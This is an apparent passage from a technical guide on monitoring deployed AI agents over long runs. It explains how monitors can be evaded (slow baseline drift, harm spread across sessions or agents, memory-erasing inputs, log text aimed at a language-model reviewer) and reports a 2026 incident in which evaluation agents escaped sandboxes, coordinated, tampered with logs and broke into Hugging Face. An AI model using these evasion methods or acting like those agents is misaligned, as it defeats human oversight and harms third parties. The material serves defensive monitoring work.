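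Older tests of this family, called conformal test martingales, have difficulty with gradual change. In simulations in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), they reacted similarly to slow harmless drift and slow harmful drift, and only sudden changes triggered them consistently. The evidence of a change could even shrink again as the changed data became the "new normal".

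### A baseline that follows the agent

The simplest adaptive baseline has the same problem, and the mathematics shows exactly how large it is. Let xₜ be a risk score between 0 and 1 for event t. The baseline is

bₜ = (1 − λ)bₜ₋₁ + λxₜ

where λ is the *forgetting rate*. With λ = 0.01, each event moves the baseline 1% of the way towards the latest score.

Now suppose the score rises by δ at every event. Let gₜ = xₜ − bₜ be the gap between score and baseline. Substituting the formula for bₜ gives

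gₜ = (1 − λ)(xₜ − bₜ₋₁) = (1 − λ)(gₜ₋₁ + δ)

The gap stops growing when gₜ equals gₜ₋₁. Solving for that value gives

g = δ(1 − λ)/λ

With λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, the gap settles at 0.0099. Over 5,000 events, or 18 hours of the spending agent's work, the score can rise by 0.5, half its range, while the gap stays below 0.01. If scores ordinarily vary by 0.1 from one event to the next, nobody would notice a gap that small.

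Choosing a smaller λ helps with slow change but makes the monitor slow to accept a harmless jump. Suppose it raises an alarm when the gap exceeds 0.1:

| λ | Gap after a slow rise of 0.5 | How long a harmless jump of 0.5 keeps the alarm on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 35 minutes |
| 0.001 | Just under 0.10 | 6 hours |
| 0.0001 | 0.39 | 2.4 days |

Only the slowest baseline catches the rise, and it would spend most of a three-day run objecting to one harmless change.

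The monitor can compare the current baseline directly with the original one. Adding up the small gaps with a running sum such as CUSUM would measure the same change, because each event moves the baseline by λ(xₜ − bₜ₋₁), so the sum of these differences is the distance the baseline has moved since the start, divided by λ.

### Keeping a fixed reference

For a direct comparison, the monitor needs a second baseline that it never updates, such as the average score in a set of approved runs. It raises an alarm when the adaptive baseline is more than 0.1 above the fixed one. In the slow rise, the alarm comes after about 1,100 events, or four hours, when the score has risen by 0.11 instead of 0.5.

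A fixed reference also raises an alarm for every lasting harmless change as large as the unsafe changes it detects. Suppose that on the second day the spending agent gradually moves from searching to bulk downloads, and its average score rises by 0.15 over 1,000 events. The average never differs from the adaptive baseline by more than 0.015, so the monitor using that baseline raises no alarm. The fixed reference raises one that lasts until the work changes again. If a company runs 1,000 copies of the agent and each makes this change once in three days, its reviewers get 1,000 harmless cases in that time but can review only 90.

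Separate references for searching, downloading and cleaning data would remove most of these alarms. The monitor should get the type of work from the group's task records, because an agent that chose its own reference could pick the most lenient one. A language model could screen the remaining alarms first, since a change that develops over hours rarely needs a response within seconds.

Some statistical tests contaminate their own reference. They rank each new score among all the scores so far, so scores from after a change join the comparison group and make later ones look ordinary. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, keep the reference fixed instead. If it contains n scores, they divide the number line into n + 1 intervals. When nothing has changed, the probability that new score t falls in interval j is

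(1 + number of earlier new scores in j) / (n + t)

The count matters because if several scores have already fallen in an interval, the reference sample probably happened to leave a wide gap there. Betting against these probabilities gives a test whose chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit.

The size of the reference still limits what the test can detect. If a change is present from the first new event, the average signal per event shrinks in proportion to (n + 1)/(n + t), where n is the number of reference scores and t is the number of new events so far. With 1,000 reference scores, the signal falls to half its initial value by event 1,000 and to 5% by event 20,000. Kuang and Xia prove that a fixed reference size limits the power of every test with the same kind of guarantee. They also show that a test for higher or lower scores misses a change that makes both very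 low and very high scores more common, so they run a second test to detect it.

A long quiet period before the change also delays detection, because most betting tests lose money while nothing is wrong. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) describes a test that reserves part of its starting money for a new bet at every event. After 8,000 normal images, this test took a median of 51 further images to detect that the images had become corrupted, compared with 245 for an earlier fixed-reference test. Its delay grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period's length, and the paper proves that no test that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm can do better in general.

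Both guarantees assume that harmless events are independent and come from the same distribution as the reference. Agents' events usually aren't independent. Events from a new workload also come from a different distribution, so a fixed-reference test detects this harmless change as readily as a dangerous one.

### What a monitor can guarantee while everything changes

One approach is to match the forgetting rate to the speed of change. A baseline with a small λ lags behind the score by about δ/λ, while random variation adds an error with variance of about σ²λ/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The sum of the squared lag and this variance is smallest at

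λ = (2δ/σ)^(2/3)

For δ = 0.0001 and σ = 0.1, the best λ is about 0.016. This baseline tracks the score as closely as possible, so the gap between them would be only 0.006, which makes the rise hard to see.

*Adaptive conformal inference* adjusts an alarm threshold instead. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced it for prediction ranges that should contain the true value a chosen share of the time. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse a version that carries over easily to a monitor:

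qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(eₜ − α)

Here q is the threshold, α is the target share of alarms, η is the step size, and e is 1 if the event's score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. An alarm raises the threshold a lot, and an event that doesn't trigger an alarm lowers it a little.

If scores lie between 0 and B, the threshold can't go far outside that range. Above B no event can raise an alarm, so the threshold falls, and below 0 every event does, so it rises. Since every excess alarm moves the threshold by η, the total number of alarms can't differ from the target by more than

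(B + η)/η

This holds for any sequence of events. With B = 1, η = 0.005 and α = 1%, the limit is 201 alarms. Over a million events, the monitor raises between about 9,800 and 10,200 alarms. Over the spending agent's 20,000 events, the guarantee is very weak, because it allows anywhere from 0 to 401 alarms.

Gibbs and Candès tested their adaptive method on predictions of stock market volatility. For Fannie Mae, a fixed method failed to cover the actual volatility during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed near the 90% target. They show results for four of twelve stocks, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but report that the adaptive method did well on all twelve. Their theory suggests making the step size proportional to the square root of the speed of change, so steps should be twice as large when change is four times as fast.

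The guarantee controls the share of all events that raise alarms, true or false, which is the wrong quantity for a safety monitor. Suppose the agent becomes unsafe and every score rises by 0.5. Each alarm raises the threshold by 0.00495, so after about 100 more alarms than usual, the threshold has also risen by 0.5. The alarm rate then returns to 1%, although the agent is still just as unsafe.

### Why the average says nothing about one hour

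A long-run average error rate also doesn't determine when the errors happen. A monitor that is allowed to be wrong on 1% of 20,000 events can be right 19,800 times and then wrong 200 times in a row. Those 200 events take the spending agent 43 minutes, compared with about an hour for the whole Medicare breach.

Forcing a monitor's average error rate closer to its target can make its decisions worse at any given moment. A perfectly calibrated monitor with a 1% error rate makes about 200 errors in 20,000 events, but chance typically moves that count up or down by about 14. If a rule requires a count much closer to 200, the monitor has to compensate for chance. For example, after a stretch that happens to have too few alarms, it has to lower its threshold and raise alarms that the evidence doesn't support.

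Gui and colleagues prove how tightly an algorithm can control its average error on any data before it does worse on stable data. Suppose the average error over T events must stay within a constant times T^(−β) of the target. For β up to 1/2, an algorithm can meet this requirement on any data, and on stable data its accumulated departure from the ideal grows like √T, the same order of magnitude as for a method designed for stable data. For larger β, the departure grows like T^β. The version with constant steps has β = 1, so its accuracy at each moment never stabilizes.

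*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a method that keeps the error rate near its target over shorter intervals too. This is a better guarantee for a monitor, but it still counts all errors equally. At a 1% error rate, the spending agent's 280 events in an hour would include about three errors, and one of them could be the login to the ministry's database.

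### Harmful change in an agent's memory

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the baseline problem by testing how a particular memory affects the agent. The paper uses *memory drift* to mean that a false or malicious memory diverts the agent, whether the change was slow or sudden. In its example, an airline-booking agent retrieves five memories, including a suspicious-looking one that has no effect and a routine-looking one that contains an attacker's payment address. The agent sends the customer's details to that address and reports a successful booking.

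Pan and colleagues replay the run to find the memory responsible. They restore the agent to the point just before an action, have GPT-5.6 Sol remove any suspicious instruction from one memory, and let the run continue with and without that edit. They record whether the edit changes the next action, stops an attack, stops a rule violation, or lets a failed task succeed. They run each comparison three times and use the majority result.

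Running these replays for every memory during live work would be far too slow, so they serve only as training data. DriftGuard, a 7-billion-parameter language model, learns to predict the four results before the agent acts, using the task, the history and the retrieved memories. If the highest of the four probabilities passes a threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the memory.

Pan and colleagues compared DriftGuard with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which judged the same information without this training. Opus 5 did best of the three when its prompt included worked examples. The table shows how many harmful memories each method caught while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

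| Test collection | Memories that caused drift | DriftGuard | Claude Opus 5 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6% | 67% | 53% |
| AgentPoison | 11% | 73% | 56% |
| MPBench | 4% | 55% | 40% |

On MPBench, only about one in five memories that DriftGuard flagged at this setting had caused drift. On AgentPoison, removing the history lowered its score for ranking harmful memories above harmless ones (the area under the precision–recall curve) from 0.61 to 0.47. Shuffling the history instead lowered the score to 0.39.

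DriftGuard did better as a live defence than one would expect from its detection figures. Three kinds of attack on three other test collections succeeded 20% to 77% of the time without a defence, 7% to 14% with an existing defence called A-MemGuard, and 3% to 6% with DriftGuard. The agents also completed more of their proper tasks with DriftGuard in every case. One reason is that its thresholds were very low, between 0.03 and 0.09, so it had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite many memories that were probably harmless. Rewriting a harmless memory does much less damage than blocking a harmless action, as long as the useful content survives.

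DriftGuard added 1.5 seconds and about 1,000 tokens per task, compared with 6.2 seconds and 2,600 tokens for A-MemGuard. Rewriting took about 80% of that time. These figures exclude the replays for the training data, which require continuing the run three separate times for each memory at each action.

Pan and colleagues edited one memory at a time, so their labels can miss two memories that are dangerous only together. They also warn that rewriting may not be safe in new settings or against unfamiliar attacks. For the spending agent, DriftGuard might catch a note that recommends a leaked password, but it would miss a permission that should have expired.

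### When to relearn the baseline

A developer should relearn the baseline after a specific, known change, such as a new model, tool or type of task. A long-lasting alarm isn't a good enough reason to relearn it, because unsafe behaviour can last too. If nobody can explain the change in behaviour, the developer should keep the old baseline until the replayed tasks and a review of the log have shown what caused the change.

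A new model version calls for the strictest treatment. *Recursive Governance* (2026) would suspend the agent at once, cancel its old baseline, clear its recent trajectories from the monitor and let it return only after it passes a new validation. Agents in the two highest risk tiers would get no exceptions. This procedure may be excessive for a tool that only formats tables, where running the old and new versions side by side might be enough. But a monitor that keeps comparing a new model with the old one's behavior can produce either constant alarms or false reassurance.

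The person who approves the new baseline shouldn't be the one who benefits most from fewer alarms. For the spending agent, a member of the group could propose the baseline, and whoever is responsible for access and security could approve it after seeing the replay results and a sample of the new runs. The baseline, like the monitor's rules, should be out of the agent's reach. The temporal rules should screen the new runs before anyone trains on them.

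The developer should keep the original reference, every later baseline, the saved tasks with all their results, and every confirmed unsafe run. A reviewer may need data from a retired model to work out when a problem began, but the developer shouldn't use that data to set the new model's thresholds. Rare harmless work, such as the end-of-year accounts, belongs in the new baseline even if it's missing from recent runs.

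Reviewers should compare each proposed baseline with the original reference as well as with the baseline it replaces. Ten approved updates that each raise the normal risk score by 0.05 add up to 0.5, the same rise that the adaptive baseline missed, and each could look reasonable to the person who approved it. Requiring approval from someone more senior once the total change passes a set limit would catch this, including when someone makes the small changes on purpose.

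## Inputs shaped to mislead a monitor over a long run

Some people have a reason to keep a monitor from raising an alarm, and an agent may learn to avoid whatever got earlier runs stopped. Recall measured on ordinary failures doesn't apply to these cases, because those failures, like most of the changes discussed so far, weren't shaped to escape notice.

Five weaknesses matter most in long runs:

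| Weakness | What stops being true | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Harm spread over many events | If every session passes, the whole is harmless | Totals that carry over between sessions |
| Harm spread over several agents | If every agent passes, the group is harmless | A joint log |
| A slow shift of the baseline | A small gap from the baseline means a small change | A reference that never updates |
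| Inputs that make a recurrent monitor forget | An old event still affects the verdict | Watching how fast the monitor forgets, and exact counters |
| Log text that addresses a language-model reviewer | The verdict depends on what the agent did | Treating log text as data, and adding signals that don't depend on it |

### How much any monitor must miss

Suppose a monitor gives each event a score. The scores follow a distribution P₀ when events are harmless and a slightly different one, P₁, after an unsafe change. Let α be the probability of a false alarm and β the probability of missing the change. Guessing gives α + β = 1, and a perfect monitor has α + β = 0.

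Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, worked out how close to 1 this sum must stay when someone hides a radio signal in noise. The argument combines three facts:

- The best possible test has α + β = 1 − V. Here V is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to any set of outcomes.
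- By *Pinsker's inequality*, V is at most √(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of evidence that sets the delay of a CUSUM.
- Divergence adds up over independent events, so n events that each deviate by d have D = nd.

Therefore, for every monitor,

α + β ≥ 1 − √(nd/2)

Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution and the change raises their average by s standard deviations. If a score is x standard deviations above the harmless average, the logarithm of p₀(x)/p₁(x) is s²/2 − sx. The average of x over harmless events is zero, so d = s²/2.

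If nd stays at 0.02, the two error probabilities add up to at least 0.9, which is barely better than guessing. This fixes s at 0.2/√n:

| Events | Shift per event, in standard deviations | Total shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 200 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00002 | 2,000 |

The total harm that can escape notice grows with the square root of the run's length. In a run 100 times as long, ten times as much harm can escape notice, but the average rate of that harm is a tenth as high.

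A constant rate of harm eventually becomes detectable. With s fixed at 0.01, the best test's error probabilities sum to 0.62 after 10,000 events and 0.05 after 160,000, a number one spending agent reaches in 24 days. Bash and colleagues prove a similar result for radio. If a sender tries to transmit more than roughly √n bits in n uses of the channel, either the listener will almost certainly detect the transmission or the receiver can't decode it reliably.

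These results assume independent events and a known harmless distribution. If the research group estimated the harmless average from 10,000 events, that estimate is uncertain by about 0.01 standard deviations. A constant shift of 0.01 could then stay hidden however long the run lasts. The scores don't have to be normally distributed, since *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024) studies the same law for other kinds of noise.

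The law also requires that unsafe activity can't imitate harmless activity exactly. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) states this as the condition that no mixture of other signals produces the same output as silence. If some mixture of unsafe actions produces exactly the usual scores, d is zero, hidden harm can grow in proportion to time, and the monitor needs a different signal.

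Better predictions reduce how much can stay hidden. According to *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (2026), the noise that matters is the variation the listener cannot predict. If the group predicts each score from the type of task and this halves the remaining standard deviation, the total that can stay hidden also halves.

The limit applies to small shifts in a score, but harm may not be proportional to the shift. A single event, such as downloading the payments table, could do serious damage, but the refusal rule catches it at once.

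### Totals that carry over

Many monitors start over with each session and so lose much of the advantage of a long record. Suppose a million events fall into 100 sessions of 10,000. If a monitor judges each session separately, a shift of 20 can stay hidden in every session, for a total of 2,000. If a monitor judged all million events together, its error probabilities for that same total shift would add up to only 0.32. For the sum to stay at 0.9, the total shift would have to be about 200.

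In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) applied this idea to users who split a harmful project across separate sessions. Experts first list the components that each kind of harm requires. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and records which components the user obtained. The monitor combines these lists across sessions and raises an alarm when the user has obtained a chosen fraction of the components for any one harm. The reviewer can then see which components the user obtained and when.

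Isak and Dressman compared this inventory with two other methods on 336 scenarios. One method judged each session separately, and the other kept the 20 most suspicious messages from the user's whole history.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Inventory of components | 75.0% | About 95% |

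Most of the improvement came simply from combining sessions. The inventory's particular advantage is that it counts each component only once, so repetition doesn't change it. When the history contained 25 copies of one session's messages, recall fell from 59% to 43% for the 20-message memory and from 73% to 66% for the inventory. But the results with fewer copies were erratic, and with 15 copies the memory did better than the inventory.

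An inventory that never shrinks can eventually make a harmless user look dangerous. Suppose a harm has five components, and each independently has a 1% chance of coming up in an innocent session. After 200 sessions, a user has a 49% chance of having all five. Letting old entries expire would reduce these false alarms, but it would also make it easier for a user to escape notice by working slowly. Isak and Dressman tested only two kinds of harm, and their method can't detect a harm unless an expert has already broken it down into components. It also keeps one inventory per user ID, so they recommend studying identifiers that are harder to spread over several accounts, such as payment methods.

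Giving a language model the whole history is simpler but may work less well. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, compared three ways of using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find attacks spread over many sessions. Both test sets contained the same 26 attacks, but in the harder set many sessions were reworded to look like authorised work. The last column shows false alarms on harmless cases that resembled attacks.

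| What the model reads | Attacks caught, easier set | Attacks caught, harder set | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The whole log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

Every log fitted easily into the model's context window, so missing text doesn't explain the poor results for the whole log. Azarafrooz argues that the many ordinary messages diluted the evidence. Selecting messages helped here, but Isak and Dressman based their 20-message memory on this design, and repetition harmed that memory the most. Azarafrooz's study is also small, uses one family of models and has a single author, who works at the company Intrinsec AI.

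All three methods missed five attacks in the harder set. In one, several agents colluded without explicit agreement, and in another, the harm passed through work that one agent delegated to another.

### One log for all the agents

Suppose the research group divides the spending project between two agents. The first is allowed to read a staff directory to check which official signed each contract, and the second is allowed to publish tables. Officials' private phone numbers could end up in a published table without either agent using a tool outside its role. A monitor can detect the violation only by connecting the published numbers with the directory they came from.

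*OpenAgentFlow* (2026) calls this kind of problem a *session-level action risk*, an action that seems reasonable alone but that the system shouldn't carry out given what has already happened. The paper proposes judging each action before it happens by its target, content and channel, the session's history, the policy in force and the origin of the data. This check matters even when no agent is malicious. The joint log needs a label that stays with the phone numbers when one agent passes them to another. If the second agent reformats them and the label is lost, the monitor may no longer recognise them.

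Joint logs also make small shifts quicker to detect. Detecting a constant shift of 0.01 standard deviations in a single spending agent took 160,000 events, or 24 days of logs, but 1,000 copies with the same shift produce that many events in about 35 minutes. But if only one copy has changed, the other 999 add noise, which makes the change about 32 times less clear in the joint total than in that copy's own log. A company therefore needs individual monitors as well as a joint one.

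The attack on Hugging Face shows how large a group of cooperating agents can become. The Indian Express reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate during an evaluation in May and June 2026, and that roughly 700 worked together in the July breach. Chetan Arora of Monash University told the paper that none of them looked suspicious individually. But the same article reports that about one in five had tried to tamper with their own activity records, which is hard to reconcile with his claim. A good monitor of single agents should have caught the tampering. A joint log could also have shown hundreds of agents exchanging messages through the same channel.

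Even a complete joint log covers only the company's own systems, so when agents from two companies negotiate or exchange data, each company records only its own side. Arora says there are no good tools yet for monitoring such exchanges.

### References that stay fixed

In the earlier example of an adaptive baseline, the risk score rose by 0.5 over 5,000 events while the gap between score and baseline never exceeded 0.01. By the divergence formula, a monitor that measures only this gap loses almost all of the evidence. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a gap of 0.0099 is a shift of 0.099 standard deviations, which provides 0.0049 units of evidence per event, or about 24 over the whole rise. If the monitor measures from a fixed reference instead, the shift grows from 0 to 5 standard deviations and provides about 21,000 units over the same events.

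The difference becomes larger when the same rise takes longer:

| Length of the rise | Evidence in the gap from the adaptive baseline | Evidence against a fixed reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 events | 24 | 21,000 |
| 50,000 events | 2.4 | 210,000 |
| 500,000 events | 0.24 | 2.1 million |

At 500,000 events, the error probabilities of any test that uses only the gap add up to at least about 0.65. A fixed reference makes the rise obvious, and a slower rise gives more evidence. These figures assume normal, independent scores and a harmless workload that doesn't change.

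An agent's permissions can drift in the same way. Arora warns that an agent may gradually gain access to more tools and systems without anyone checking whether it still needs them for its original task. The fixed reference here is the original written list of what the agent may do. If the spending agent started with 12 permissions and now has 31, someone should compare all 31 with that list, even if a person approved each addition.

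### Monitors that can be made to forget

Researchers have found that certain inputs can make selective state-space models lose most of what they had stored. In a monitor built on such a model, these inputs could erase its record of the refusal at event 4,212, and its later scores might still look normal.

*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) monitors the forgetting directly. At each token, a Mamba model multiplies the numbers in its memory by a set of factors. The largest of these is the *spectral radius*, ρ, and when it is near 0, the model loses nearly everything in its memory. SpectralGuard calculates ρ in all 24 layers of a small Mamba model and passes each layer's average ρ, its variation and a related measure to a simple classifier.

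Bonetto tested the detector on equal numbers of harmless inputs and inputs meant to destroy the model's memory. Only some of the harmful inputs were adapted to avoid detection.

| Detector | Harmful inputs | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | Not adapted | 70% | 67% | 0.619 |
| All layers | Not adapted | 98% | 6% | 0.961 |
| All layers | Adapted to the detector | 80% | 10% | 0.842 |

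The single-layer version did worse than flagging every input, which would have given an F1 of 0.667. The full version does much better and slows the model by about 15%. But if it wrongly flagged 6% of the spending agent's 20,000 events, reviewers would get 1,200 false alarms in three days.

There is good reason to doubt that the figures would hold elsewhere. The harmless inputs were sentences from Wikipedia and many of the harmful ones were scrambled text, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise scrambling. In a related experiment with GPT-2, a control classifier that used only the wording separated the two kinds of input perfectly. Bonetto accepts that this experiment proves nothing about GPT-2's memory, but the same problem could affect the main results.

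Bonetto's theoretical memory horizon of 1.17 million tokens for ρ = 0.98 is also almost certainly a mistake. The model's observed horizon was about 1,000 tokens at most, and Bonetto attributes the gap to the theory giving only an upper limit. But a simplified formula in the same paper gives about 600 tokens with the paper's own values, and getting 1.17 million from the full formula would require taking the logarithm of a number with more than 10,000 digits. The paper's claim that an attack cuts the horizon from over a million tokens to 45 depends on this figure.

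SpectralGuard's guarantee is also conditional. The monitor will detect every attack on the model's memory that pushes ρ below a threshold, but Bonetto acknowledges that nobody has proved that every attack on the memory must do so. Because ρ is only the largest factor, it can stay high while the number that holds the refusal fades. A more direct check would multiply the factors since the refusal to track how much of it remains, and reload it from an explicit record if less than 1% is left. SpectralGuard is the work of one independent researcher, so others need to confirm it.

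Some support for watching a model's internal numbers comes from *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026), by a separate group at Ghent University. *CLASP* describes a detector that screens text before another model reads it, using a Mamba model's internal outputs to classify each token. On 2,483 CVs, with harmful and harmless passages inserted into copies, the detector identified affected documents with an F1 of 0.993. This fell to 0.916 on average for patterns unlike those in its training data. At 1,032 tokens a second, it could read the spending agent's six million tokens in about 1.6 hours, which is fast enough for a three-day run. But the test used only 15 harmful patterns, and CVs are quite different from agent logs.

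Exact counters and automata avoid this problem because they have no forgetting rate that an input could change, but they still depend on events being labelled correctly.

### Text that addresses the reviewer

Outsiders write much of the text in an agent's log, including web pages, file names and error messages. A language-model reviewer reads this text in the same context as its own instructions, and may treat a sentence in the log as a command or as a verdict it can trust. The reviewer's decision then depends partly on what an outsider wrote about the event.

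The usual defence is to mark log content as data and tell the reviewer not to follow instructions in it. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, found that combining this with restricting the reviewer to fixed answers reduced the average success rate of misleading log text from 26.6% to 11.8%. They tested only gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model, on artificial logs, so a current reviewer may do better or worse.

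*Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) takes a similar approach with Sieve, a tool that uses a language model to write code for searching security logs. Sieve gives the model sample lines to show the log's format and instructs it not to treat them as commands. The paper describes its protections as "defense-in-depth measures, not guarantees", because a misleading line could still lead the model to write plausible code that returns the wrong results. For logs that outsiders can influence, the paper suggests having a person review the code before it runs on critical sources, and generating the code several times to see whether the results agree.

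Repeating the same kind of reading may not be enough. Azarafrooz's harder set reworded the attacks to get past the model that read each session separately, but the rewording also cut the whole-log reader's catches from 23 to 13. Together the two readers caught 19 of 26 attacks, whereas one of them alone had caught all 26 on the easier set. A developer who estimated their combined recall on the harder set from the easier one would have greatly overestimated it.

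An independent check should use different evidence from the reviewer. If misleading text gets past the reviewer 12% of the time and a code-based check independently misses 30% of the same cases, both fail only 3.6% of the time. The code-based check could use the website's status code, the network gateway's record of the request or the list of permissions, because persuasive text on a web page doesn't change any of these.

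The reviewer also shouldn't be able to cancel an alarm from such a check based on log text alone. Pandey and Bhujang recommend allowing a model to advise against action only when explicit, machine-checkable evidence supports it. Suppose a tool returns a note claiming that the ministry has approved access, just before the spending agent downloads the payments table. The reviewer might believe the note, but under this rule it can't cancel the alarm without a record from the separate approval system. If there is no record, the alarm stands until a person checks with the ministry.

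## Testing a monitor and what deployed monitors have caught

An alarm prevents harm only if the monitor covers the unsafe activity, detects it and alerts someone who acts in time. According to Diario TI (2026), Google DeepMind's June 2026 plan for controlling its own agents proposes measuring much the same things: coverage, ability to detect and response time.

Suppose 90% of a company's unsafe cases reach its monitor, the monitor catches 90% of those, and staff respond in time to 80% of the resulting alarms. The company then stops

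0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 64.8%

of its unsafe cases, or about 65%. Perfect recall would raise this only to 72%, while a perfect response would raise it to 81%. The company would gain more from hiring night staff than from a better detector.

Each figure has to describe unsafe cases. Companies usually report coverage as a share of all activity, which can be very different from the share of unsafe cases covered. If half of the unsafe cases happen in the 10% of activity that no monitor reads, the company stops only 36% of them.

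A developer can test a monitor in four main ways:

| Test | What it can measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying a recorded incident | Whether and when today's monitor would have raised an alarm | Other kinds of incident, and whether anyone would have acted |
| Planting known faults | Recall on those faults, and the staff's response if nobody warns them | Faults that nobody thought to plant |
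| Auditing a random sample of unflagged activity | An upper limit on the share of misses | Misses that the auditor can't recognise, and activity outside the log |
| Independent review | Whether the company's claims survive outside checks | Whatever the reviewers lack the time or access to examine |

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The agents ran in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. They could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted and many agents shared. Agents used Artifactory to exchange messages, then to reach the internet, and finally to break into Hugging Face to look for solutions to their tasks.

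OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report show that people had several chances to stop this:

| Date in 2026 | What people or monitors noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and getting internet access that the rules didn't allow | The leaders who handled the July response didn't know how significant this was |
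| 27 June | A security tool detected a port sweep, a search for network services that accept connections | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run needn't stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the collapse of Artifactory under heavy agent activity | Staff took Artifactory offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known flaw, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken in between 11 and 13 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
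| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual requests involving Artifactory credentials | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations and linked them to the break-in the next day |

The alarm on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and staff traced it to the right evaluation. They found agents using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network, but they let the run continue. A test that only counted alarms would score this as a success, even though the response failed.

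Monitoring coverage was also incomplete. OpenAI already used monitors that read agents' reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but it didn't run them on these evaluations, so they could not have caught anything there, however high their recall.

### OpenAI's system in October 2026

OpenAI then expanded its monitoring. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* and Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) explain how the layers work.

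Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which OpenAI has set to catch as much as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. The company is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also passes on a random 5% of the activity they clear. Activity from OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's coding agent, goes straight to layer 1. So does activity from training its most advanced models with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for its results.

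Layer 1 is a language model that reads the monitored agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls, with the same context the agent had when it acted. If it flags something, an investigating agent in layer 2 can read the monitored agent's whole history, look up what an evaluation was for, and run code in an isolated environment. One version looks for security incidents that need intervention, and another for behaviour worth studying. For sensitive work, layer 3 compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

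The timing of the checks limits how early an alarm can come. For internal Codex traffic and advanced training runs, layer 1 runs when the agent finishes a turn and whenever it summarises earlier work to make room in its context window. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards a maximum of 30 minutes between checks. The spending agent logs about 140 events in that time. If checks ran exactly every 30 minutes and misconduct began at a random moment, the next check would start 15 minutes later on average, and the review would add to the delay.

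The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI says in its technical report that it is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

The response is slower outside advanced training. Diario TI reports that alerts there reach people only during working hours, and that OpenAI has switched them off for internal Codex traffic. Forty working hours are 24% of a week, and an alert at 5 pm on Friday would wait 64 hours, until 9 am on Monday. So OpenAI could monitor all its Codex traffic, as it says it does, and still stop few incidents there in time. Diario TI gives false alarms as another reason for limiting alerts, which is an example of the trade-off between recall and reviewers' time.

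OpenAI says its monitors cover every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) claimed that monitoring covers most internal and external deployment settings for the company's frontier models, including every internal deployment with tools.

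### Replaying the incident

In a replay, a developer gives the current monitor the recorded events of a past incident in their original order and notes when it raises an alarm. Comparing that time with the incident's timeline shows how long the monitor took to detect the problem and how much warning it would have given before the harm.

Monitoring through logs works only if the logs are intact. OpenAI said in its technical report that some of its agents had tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, mostly to fool the program that graded their tasks. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors read.

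OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. In August the company had claimed more than a day's warning. These are OpenAI's own figures, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of the replay.

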